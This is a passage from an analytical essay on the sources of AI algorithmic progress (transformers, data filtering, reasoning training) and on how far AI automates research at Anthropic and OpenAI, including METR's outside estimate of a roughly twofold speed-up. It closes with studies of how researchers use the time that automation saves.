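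The results also cast doubt on a common argument for steady, incremental progress, which is that efficiency has risen smoothly year after year. Suppose a laboratory trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with a growing budget. Its efficiency would appear to rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stay at a constant 2× relative to an ordinary transformer. The smooth rise could therefore come from one old invention and larger budgets. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) treats this dependence on scale as weak evidence against projecting past rates of algorithmic progress into the future.

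### How much came from better data

Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues from experience that better data made far more difference over the previous three years than most changes to algorithms. His main exceptions are RLVR and mid-training (an extra stage of training on selected data), but he says both depend heavily on their datasets.

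Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this on small models. They trained models on different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10<sup>19</sup> operations of compute, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12× gain, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7×. The combined gain was about 1.57× a year, or 15× over the six years, well short of the 44× from multiplying the two gains.

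All the recipes used transformers, so the experiment leaves out the largest item in the table above. Most of the text datasets were subsets of the same web crawl, so the gains came mainly from better filtering rather than from the new data sources that Jack Morris credits for past breakthroughs.

Better data filtering fits Clark's picture of progress well, since a researcher can try a filter, train a small model and keep whatever works. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's view that automated researchers could run such tests themselves. The reader who replied to Clark on Import AI was less hopeful, because this reader thinks work on data quality still depends a lot on taste.

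Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Much of it made larger training runs possible by preventing crashes and other failures that appear only at scale. Small experiments can't capture that benefit. Large models may also need less carefully filtered training data, because they have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text.

Ho thinks both data and scale matter but is not sure either explanation fully makes sense. In favour of the data explanation, he notes that models improved a good deal over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A change that helps only in larger training runs can't easily explain that.

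### What prediction loss misses

All of these experiments concern pretraining, and a fixed-loss measure would capture almost none of the gains from RLHF and RLVR. Loss on ordinary text measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, and neither method does much to improve that. DeepSeek's large gain in competition mathematics could easily not have shown up in a chart of prediction loss.

One way to avoid this problem is to use benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating earlier GPT models' scores to their pretraining compute. They then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's. On a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain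 was about 9×. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, their central estimate was about 10×, with a range from 1× to 100×.

Roughly half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from letting the model think for longer when answering. With extended thinking, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text, so extra computation each time someone uses the model offsets part of the saving in training. The benchmarks probably also make reasoning models look better than they are, because most have clear right answers, like the tasks used in RLVR. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

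The paper suggests that reasoning training may have been a bigger advance than the transformer, at least on these benchmarks. However, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at 352× for 2023 budgets. Ranking the two advances makes little sense, because the two figures use different measures and the transformer's value depends heavily on scale.

As a rough calculation, suppose a new paradigm worth 10× arrives every two and a half years, the time between InstructGPT and o1-preview. If pretraining efficiency also grows by 3× a year, it gains about 16× over the same period, and the new paradigm supplies 46% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. If all efficiency gains together amount to 10× a year, as Ho guesses, the paradigm's share is 40%. With the full range of 1× to 100× for the paradigm, its share could be from zero to 80%.

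These shares count only the first models built with a new paradigm, leave out growth in computing power, and depend on tests that suit RLVR. Still, they suggest that new paradigms account for a substantial part of progress, though not clearly most of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* is consistent with this, as its index of capabilities began rising almost twice as fast around the time reasoning models appeared.

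### Why a rare idea needs many small fixes

Some of the gain from RLVR is due to earlier work on pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) pretrained models on human chess games and then applied RLVR. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after RLVR, and those pretrained on more data also gained more from each increase in reinforcement learning. A language model with one billion parameters trained on mathematical text showed a similar pattern. So years of routine work on pretraining increased the gains available from RLVR before anyone had made it work at scale.

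*Select and Improve* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, found that the largest gain from reinforcement learning came from models learning to choose among strategies already present in their pretraining data. It observed no new reasoning patterns. If this also holds for frontier models, improvements in pretraining data account for part of what RLVR achieved.

Good ideas can also look unimpressive until someone scales them up. Ho thinks RLHF and reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on models as small as GPT-2. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a team at the University of Chicago, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

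Clark's account and the efficiency experiments therefore conflict less than they appear to. Clark describes how researchers spend most of their effort, while Gundlach and colleagues trace where the savings in compute came from. A field can spend nearly all its time on fixes and still owe most of its gains to a few ideas. Without the transformer, researchers would have put the same fixes and budgets into a design that improved more slowly with scale. They also needed the fixes to train transformers large enough for their advantage to become so great. Because the transformer and the fixes each make the other more valuable, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

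Clark expects that progress would continue, but more slowly, if no more big ideas came along. Gundlach and colleagues suggest instead that future gains may depend on fundamentally new designs, because the small improvements they tested added up to little. The data experiments fit Clark's view better, since better filtering alone gave a 12× gain, though laboratories can't keep making such gains indefinitely by refiltering the same web pages.

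Automated engineering could speed up progress even if the next paradigm arrives no sooner, because it would shorten the years of fixes an existing paradigm needs before it works well. A paradigm found two years early would bring most of its benefits early only if the fixes, the data and the larger training runs also came early.

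## How much AI research is automated, and has progress sped up?

AI systems now write most of the code at Anthropic, and by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had been a year or two earlier. An outside review attributes most of that speed-up to AI. But progress across the field sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when AI wrote very little of the code, so a faster pace can have other causes.

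### What the laboratories say AI does

Almost every figure on automation inside the laboratories comes from the laboratories themselves. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its production software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure probably understates Claude's share, because Anthropic can't trace every line to its author and some of the lines not credited to Claude came from automatic generators.

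Anthropic also says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The two figures together imply that little of Claude's code replaced code that engineers used to write. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now. Claude writes at least 640 of the 800, and at most 100 of those can have replaced lines that the engineer used to write. The rest is extra output. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, but nobody had been about to do it, so the fixes freed very little time.

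In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached this level in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% had reached at least level 3, where AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, so about two-thirds was at level 3 itself. None was at level 5, where AI works without people. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic calls the index a prototype and based it on Slack messages and other internal documents.

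At level 4, which the company calls "leads", a person still supplies the goal. The name is easy to misread, and the headline of Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* makes it sound as if Claude chooses the direction. The index also measures shares of work rather than gains in speed. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole would finish only 1.35 times as fast.

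OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Agent running time had first exceeded human working time only in June. The median user's daily agent use would have cost more than $600 at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Running time is a poor guide to useful work, however, because it includes time agents spend making no progress.

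The two companies also define success differently. Anthropic counts a coding session as successful only if another copy of Claude judges that Claude clearly completed the task without corrections. By this measure, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. OpenAI also counts tasks that an agent finished with human help. A human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

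Some of OpenAI's evidence depends less on anyone's judgement. Its researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they are asking them instead. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. This is good evidence that agents have taken over some routine troubleshooting, but it doesn't show how much time that saved.

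OpenAI also rates its models on their capacity to improve AI. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the models it released in July reached the level it calls High. In November, the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released model to reach that level. The tests include finding out why past experiments at OpenAI failed, cutting the training time of a small language model, and improving a trained model within a fixed budget. OpenAI sets the problem in every test, so a High rating is evidence that the model can do more of the engineering, but only indirect evidence that OpenAI's research is moving faster.

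In October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, reviewed the public evidence in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*. They concluded that AI already automates significant parts of AI research but that it is unclear how much this accelerates the work. They found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda. They also point out that nobody systematically reports how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that AI generated. The second of these matters most for whether AI itself might find a new paradigm, and it can't be worked out from figures on code.

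### Why staff estimates run so high

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with its model Mythos Preview compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. By October, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported a few months earlier for another model, Mythos 5.

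The October figure appeared in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR put little trust in the polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its reasons: staff answered informal Slack polls with little effort, and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a researcher who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the result.

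People can also be wrong about whether AI tools speed them up, even on work they have just done. In METR's randomised trial of 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools were much weaker than the agents of late 2026, so we can infer little from the slowdown itself about work at Anthropic now.

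METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, also stresses how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic cites METR's research, concedes that many respondents in March may not have thought carefully about the question, and expects the true gain was somewhat below fourfold. It still considers it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

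### An outside review of Anthropic's pace

METR tried to measure progress directly in an assessment published on 5 November 2026. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed employees, and saw data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) that METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

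The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× |
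| METR's figure, with newer unreleased models added | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| METR's range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9× |
| METR's figure with models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, but possibly 1.3× or 3× |

The third and fourth rows come from Bot Mutiny. According to it, METR gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4×. Either the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the first is right, some of the apparent speed-up comes from old scores that were too low.

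METR's overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks. The benchmarks favour work that is easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement. Infobae reports that METR also considered whether progress between 2023 and 2025 had been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. A bigger problem for readers is that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, even to people who saw all of it.

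Anthropic's view has been close to METR's, though more guarded. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company described the speedup from AI as considerable but less than twofold in its public August risk report. The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

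These statements are easier to reconcile if we separate the total speed-up from the part that AI caused. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the increase is 0.72, so AI's part is a speed-up of about 1.7×. Anthropic could therefore be improving its models nearly twice as fast as before without AI having doubled the pace. At the top of METR's range, though, the same calculation gives 2.6×.

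The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is crossed when AI greatly accelerates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it again decided that the model did not reach its threshold for accelerated research. The blogger thezvi objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that nobody could be confident of this after METR's report. The objection seems fair, since METR's range includes values both below and above a doubling.

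Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but that it is hard to say by how much. His agreement adds little independent support because he was looking at the same data from inside the company.

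### One jump or a lasting change of pace?

A year of fast progress can come from a lasting increase in speed or from a single jump. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year, and one unusually good model adds another 9 points. Growth that year will be 1.9 times the usual amount, but if the index rises by 10 points again the next year, the underlying pace never changed.

The public record alone fits a single jump fairly well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), thezvi grants that one could argue from released models alone that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise followed the old trend. He was always sceptical of that reading, and he says the newer internal models rule it out. METR's data included three of these models, which finished training between July and October 2026 and helped raise the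 estimate from 1.7× to 1.9×.

Outsiders can't test those models, so they can only partly check the argument. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the second of the three, but according to thezvi, METR tested an earlier version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The most capable of the three, which finished training last, was still unreleased when METR published.

Anthropic's trend may also have changed because the company was catching up with OpenAI. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the original Epoch index, and in November the two companies' best models were about level. A company that closes a gap with a rival improves faster than the field for a while, because it can copy what already works elsewhere or put more money into it. thezvi thinks there is at least some chance that the change comes from catching up and a shift in the company's focus. Catching up would also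 fit the lower figure of 1.4× that METR got when it included every developer's models, although that figure has other explanations.

Release dates have also become a less reliable measure of the pace of progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards. A plot of capability against release date will therefore show slower progress than OpenAI is making internally. The same is true for Anthropic, which also has unreleased models.

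### Did automation cause the speed-up?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, an obvious alternative explanation, did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. Laboratories have enlarged their training runs for years, but steady growth in compute should produce steady progress. Compute could explain an acceleration only if its growth had also accelerated.

Other uses of computing power are harder to rule out. A laboratory can put more computing power into experiments without enlarging its final training runs, and better experiments lead to better models. According to OpenAI's own records, its number of experiments per active experimenter rose along with the use of coding agents and reached its highest level in August 2026. But the company's computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025. Either could have produced the extra experiments, and agents are of limited use to a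 researcher with no computing power left.

METR guesses that AI accounts for 80%, but calls this estimate very uncertain. Staff told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that work AI does without people still plays a smaller part, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. AI's share has grown since then, so the first months of the speed-up are the weakest evidence for automation.

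The field also sped up once before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Hardly any of this speedup can be due to automated engineering. Anthropic says that from 2023 to 2025, people used chatbots to write short pieces of code and copied the output into their editors by hand. The number of lines of code merged per engineer stayed flat until 2025.

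Even allowing for some doubts, the timing fits a new training paradigm much better than it fits automation. Laboratories were then developing reasoning models with RLVR, although OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until September 2024, five months after the apparent change in pace. A date estimated from scattered scores can easily be wrong by several months, and the high scores of later reasoning models may have shifted the estimate, but something else may also have raised the pace first. The benchmarks also favour models trained with RLVR.

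The two speed-ups are about the same size, roughly 1.9× each, but one is for the whole field and the other is for a single company. METR's baseline began in March 2024, so it covers most of the period in which reasoning models raised the pace. If both estimates are right, Anthropic's recent speed-up comes on top of the one RLVR had already brought. Anthropic may also have benefited from RLVR later than its competitors did. It was behind OpenAI on the index, and part of its gain since October 2025 could come from RLVR as laboratories learned to use it on longer and harder tasks.

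METR's time horizons are a separate measure of pace. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic, horizons now double roughly every four months, down from every seven. The three models that Anthropic lists don't show doublings getting faster as AI took over the coding, so they aren't evidence that automation caused the apparent acceleration.

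| Anthropic model | Approximate date | Time horizon | Average doubling time since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 4 minutes | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | a year later | 1.5 hours | 2.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | a year after that | 12 hours | 4 months |

The horizon grew faster in the first of these two years, when reasoning models arrived, than in the second, when coding agents came into wide use. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, and a lower figure for Sonnet 3.7 would make the two years look more alike. Still, the results suggest that the change from seven months to four came before agents did most of the programming.

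Time horizons don't show whether progress sped up later in 2026, because the tasks used to measure them became too easy. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure without new tasks. If horizons kept doubling every four months from 12 hours in early 2026, they would have reached about 48 hours by the autumn. If they doubled every two months instead, they would have reached about 192 hours. METR's existing tasks can't distinguish between these two cases.

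The evidence since October 2025 therefore gives limited support to the claim that automation speeds up AI progress. METR's staff had better access than any other outsiders, and thezvi notes that at least some of them had not expected a substantial acceleration. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who also studies automated AI research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who change their minds after seeing confidential data are more persuasive than people who find what they expected, but everyone else still has to take the most important part of the evidence on trust.

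Even if METR is right about the cause, its estimate doesn't show whether new paradigms will arrive sooner. No successor to RLVR has publicly become established, so Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace by refining existing methods. That would support Jack Clark's view that AI can speed up progress by fixing what breaks, without any radical ideas. But McCandlish says that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give other companies a roadmap for going faster. The redacted details might be better ways to organise thousands of agents, or they might include a training method that nobody outside Anthropic knows about.

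## Do researchers freed from routine work turn to new ideas?

Researchers freed from routine work do try new things, but mostly things that are new to them rather than to their field, such as an unfamiliar programming language or a new use for a familiar method. No published study has measured whether machine-learning researchers put their saved hours into new training methods. The best evidence comes from academics who got a cheap motion sensor in 2010 and open-source programmers who got an early coding assistant in 2022, and neither group is much like the staff of an AI laboratory. Anthropic has studied its own staff but couldn't tell where their saved time went.

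### How researchers spent their time before coding agents

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports on hour-long interviews that Epoch AI held with eight AI researchers and engineers. Half had worked on large language models at leading laboratories or on major open-source models. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. Six said that planning and choosing hypotheses were extremely important, but their descriptions suggested that this work took little dedicated time.

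Researchers' estimates of how much time an agent could save varied widely. One researcher, who had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single component, thought an agent that could carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their work. Another expected it to save only hours or days in a project lasting several months. A third estimated that debugging took about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails as debugging.

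If choosing ideas takes researchers so little time, giving them more hours may not produce many more good ideas. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, 24 of them on implementation and two on deciding what to try. If an agent took over the implementation, the researcher could spend 26 hours deciding, 13 times as many as before, but few people would have 13 times as many good ideas. Getting results sooner might help more than the free hours do. Owen describes researchers as moving back and forth between hypotheses, experiments and results, so a faster experiment also lets them form the next hypothesis sooner.

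Two of the researchers worried about losing touch with the details of the code. One said that when you do something new, writing the code yourself and seeing every decision you have to make is part of doing good research.

The people who choose research directions also spent the least time on engineering. Owen's more senior interviewees did less of it because they had moved towards managing other researchers. An agent mostly replaces the work of their junior colleagues and frees little of their own time.

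### What the Kinect did to researchers' topics

The closest thing to an experiment on researchers began in November 2010, when Microsoft released the Kinect, a $150 motion-sensing controller for its Xbox console. A week later, a Spanish student published software that connected it to ordinary computers. Until then, computer scientists who studied motion had written their own complex programs to work out depth and movement from camera images. The Kinect now did much of this for them. Nobody had expected it, so they could not have planned for it.

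Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, compared researchers' publications in the four years before and the four years after the launch. They studied insiders, who had already published on motion sensing, and outsiders, who first published on it after the launch. They matched both groups with other researchers in computer science and electrical engineering who had a similar number of papers, number of co-authors and range of topics before the launch. The estimated effect is the change in each group minus the change in its matches. Insiders, for example, rose from 1.18 papers a year to 1.25, while their matches fell from 1.21 to 1.15.

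Furman and Teodoridis used an algorithm to sort each year's abstracts into about 50 topics based on which words tended to appear together.

| Change relative to matched researchers | Insiders | Outsiders | Outsiders, leaving out their motion-sensing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | +9% | +65% | +36% |
| Different topics per year | +5% | +43% | +21% |
| Topics new since the previous year, weighted by how different they were | +7% | +66% | +22% |

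The insiders are the better guide to AI laboratories because the Kinect automated their own work. The number of different topics they worked on rose by only 5%, or about one extra topic every six years. The rise was larger for those who had specialised most in motion sensing, which fits the idea that people branch out more when a machine takes over more of their work.

The outsiders' figures look more impressive but are harder to trust. These researchers are in the group only because they took up motion sensing after the launch, and anyone who takes up a new subject will cover a wider range of topics. Leaving out their motion-sensing papers removes part of this problem, but people who try a new tool may have been about to become more productive or more adventurous anyway.

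In both groups, the number of different topics grew more slowly than the number of papers. The researchers may therefore have worked on more topics because they published more, without choosing bolder projects. That would still help if discoveries depend on luck and trying more directions improves the odds, but it doesn't suggest that free time makes people more original.

The examples in the study are mostly new applications. One insider adapted computer-vision methods to diagnose malaria and identify tumours. An outsider who had worked on sound began combining audio and video to detect seizures in infants. The Kinect also drew many people to motion sensing. Among authors new to the publication database, the share with a motion-sensing paper in their first year rose from 1% in 2010 to 2.5% in 2014. Individual researchers can therefore broaden their range while the field as a whole concentrates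 more on the same subject.

Some of the effect may have come from the lower price, since comparable earlier 3D cameras cost $10,000 to $20,000. Furman and Teodoridis think the price mattered little to established motion-sensing laboratories, but accept that it may have let outsiders try things they would not otherwise have considered. They also stress that academics are unusually free to choose their own topics and divide their time. Company employees usually need approval to change direction.

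### What programmers did with Copilot

Programmers are closer to the people in AI laboratories in one respect, because the tool that helped them wrote code. In June 2022 GitHub, a website where people store and share software, publicly released Copilot, an assistant that suggests the next lines as a programmer types. It was based on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. GitHub gave it free to the maintainers of top-ranked open-source projects and kept the ranking formula secret. Developers just above and just below the cut-off should therefore have been much alike, except that those above it got Copilot free.

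Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, compared these developers over two years. Free access raised the share of their recorded activity spent on coding by 5.4 percentage points, from about 44%. It lowered the share spent on project management, such as sorting through bug reports and reviewing other people's changes, by 10 points, from about 40%.

A tool that made coding easier led people to code more. Economists generally expect people to do more of an activity when it becomes easier, and surveys suggest that open-source developers prefer coding to management anyway. For a machine-learning researcher, the equivalent would be running more experiments, which may or may not involve more new ideas.

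Developers with free access also explored more. On average, they worked on 15 more projects that were new to them than developers without it, and their exposure to new programming languages was 22% higher. Frank Nagle, who co-wrote the study, calls this "low-cost experimentation" in an MIT Sloan article. They also worked in much smaller groups, with 17 fewer collaborators from a baseline of 22. Working alone makes it easier to try an odd idea without persuading anyone, but it also means hearing fewer such ideas from others.

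The figures for coding and management are shares of recorded actions, which can change even if nobody spends their time differently. Suppose a developer records 44 coding actions, 37 management actions and 19 others in a week. If Copilot doubles the coding actions while the time spent on each activity stays the same, coding rises from 44% to 61% of the total and management falls from 37% to 26%.

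The size of the shift is also hard to believe. Free access raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot from about 10% to about 16%. If only users changed their habits, that 16% would have had to cut management by more than 60 points each to produce an average fall of 10 points, but management made up only about 40% of activity to begin with. Perhaps the users were very unusual, many more developers took up the tool later, or developers on the two sides of the cut-off differed in some other way. The effects on coding and management also shrank to roughly a quarter or a third of their peak after the first year, which Hoffmann and colleagues link to GitHub's yearly review of who qualified.

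### New kinds of work at Anthropic

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* is the only detailed study of this kind from inside a frontier laboratory. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code. On average, staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so this extra work was about 16% of the total.

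The 27% is imprecise because respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* chose from bands of 20 percentage points. Someone who chose the lowest band could have meant anything from none of their work to a fifth of it. The answers also weren't anonymous, and people with strong feelings about Claude may have been more likely to respond.

The extra work included larger versions of existing projects, nice-to-have data dashboards, documentation, testing, and exploration that wouldn't have been worth doing by hand. Only the exploration sounds much like a search for new ideas, and Anthropic doesn't say how much of the extra work it made up. In the usage records, 8.6% of Claude Code tasks were fixes for what staff call "papercuts", such as badly organised code that people would normally leave alone.

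Some of the work was closer to research. The pretraining team used Claude Code mostly to build new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments. A researcher described running many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to the same problem, and compared this to having "a million horses" instead of one faster car. This is good evidence that people test more approaches. But the researcher had already chosen the problem, and the pretraining team's extra experiments could have ranged from testing a new training objective to another round of tuning.

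Staff said they mostly kept high-level thinking and design for themselves, though this was changing. Design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code tasks between February and August 2025.

Anthropic didn't measure how many hours people spent supervising agents and checking their output. More than half of those surveyed said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, and engineers described going back and forth with Claude and validating its output. One person estimated that their work had shifted by at least 70% towards reviewing and revising code. Agents have become far more capable since then, so the time needed to check each task may have fallen even as the number of tasks has grown.

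For most kinds of task, people reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more when they used Claude. But some spent much more time on a task because they had to clean up Claude's code or make sense of code they had not written. Others spent longer because they persisted with problems they would once have abandoned. Anthropic says it's unclear whether people put the time they saved into more engineering, other work, reviewing Claude's output, or life outside work.

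One of the engineers described a drawback similar to the one Owen's interviewees had worried about. When you debug a hard problem yourself, the engineer said, you read documents and code that don't help you solve it, but you learn how the whole system works. Claude takes you straight to the problem, so you learn less about the system.

### Where else the time could go

In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) describes asking one of Google's Gemini models to run some experiments. The model wrote the scripts, debugged them and launched the jobs in fifteen minutes for less than a dollar. He or one of his students would have needed a day or two.

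Raffel expects conferences to receive far more mediocre papers, because these now take so little effort to produce. But he hopes that researchers will drop projects with dull results and try something more ambitious. That is much easier after a few weeks of work than after a year, when a researcher will understandably want to publish anyway. Which of these happens depends on what the field rewards, and saving time doesn't change that by itself. A laboratory racing to improve its next model also has reasons to prefer safe projects.

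Researchers could spend some of the time they save on new chores. The University of Manchester article *How are everyday scientific practices influenced by automation and digitalization?* reports on a study of synthetic biologists by Barbara Ribeiro and others, which found that mundane work persisted as robots and digital tools arrived. The study describes this work as "amplified and diversified". Agents also create chores, such as writing instructions, reading logs and working out whether a surprising result is real. Some of these disappear as agents improve, but human code review is a bottleneck at Anthropic, which shows how quickly extra output can use up the time saved by automation.

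Researchers could also test more variants of the same idea. Agents probably save a larger share of the work on a familiar experiment, which resembles code the model has seen and usually comes with a score to improve, than on a strange one. If the time to test a variant fell from five days to one, and the time to test a new kind of training fell from 50 days to 25, both would be faster, but testing the new kind of training would go from taking as long as 10 variants to taking as long as 25. A laboratory that chose experiments by the time they take would then move towards variants. These figures are invented, and the effect would disappear if agents saved as large a share of the work on unfamiliar experiments. The rise in OpenAI's experiments per researcher doesn't show whether researchers are testing more variants or more new ideas, because it counts both.

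Managers may also move researchers to product work. A researcher who can now build a user interface is useful to a company with customers, and Anthropic's staff reported doing this kind of work outside their usual expertise. This can be a sensible use of their time without bringing the next training paradigm any closer.

A laboratory could instead keep its output the same and hire fewer junior researchers, in which case the saved hours wouldn't give anyone more free time. Anthropic's study has no figures on hiring, but some senior engineers said that junior colleagues now brought them fewer questions because the junior staff asked Claude first. That might free a little of the senior engineers' time, but it might also mean fewer of the conversations in which junior researchers learn how to judge an idea.

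### What data would settle the question

Owen suggested using screen recordings or something similar to measure how researchers spend their time. That would show whether they were spending less time on implementation and whether review had taken up the time saved. To find out whether they were pursuing new directions, a laboratory would also need to sort its projects, including abandoned ones, into those that refine a current training paradigm and those that depart from it. It would then track the hours and experimental compute that each kind received.

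The number of unconventional projects matters as well as their share. A laboratory might run 200 projects a year, 10 of which depart from current methods, and after automation run 500, 20 of which do. It would then be testing twice as many new directions, even though the fall in their share from 5% to 4% could look like a retreat to safe work. If only 10 of the 500 departed from current methods, the saved time would not have led to more new ideas at that laboratory.

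Deciding which projects count as new ideas would be difficult. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues trained a model on its own correct reasoning, and a sensible reviewer at the time could have classified that work as a minor variation on fine-tuning. Several people would have to classify each project before anyone knew the results, and the laboratory would have to report how often they disagreed.

Even with good records, it would be hard to tell whether better agents had led researchers to new ideas, because laboratories gain staff, money and computing power at the same time. A laboratory could separate these effects by giving a new internal model to randomly chosen teams first. A head start of a few weeks would be enough to measure changes in coding or review, but people take much longer to change the direction of their research, and few laboratories would keep their best model from half their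 researchers for a year.

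## How much could faster engineering shorten the wait?

If engineering took up 40% of the wait for a new paradigm, making it five times faster would cut the wait by about a third. Automation could also let a laboratory test more ideas at once, which might shorten the wait by a fifth to a half. These figures come from invented examples, because the published record doesn't show how long each part of the work on RLHF or RLVR took.

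### The limit on a single project

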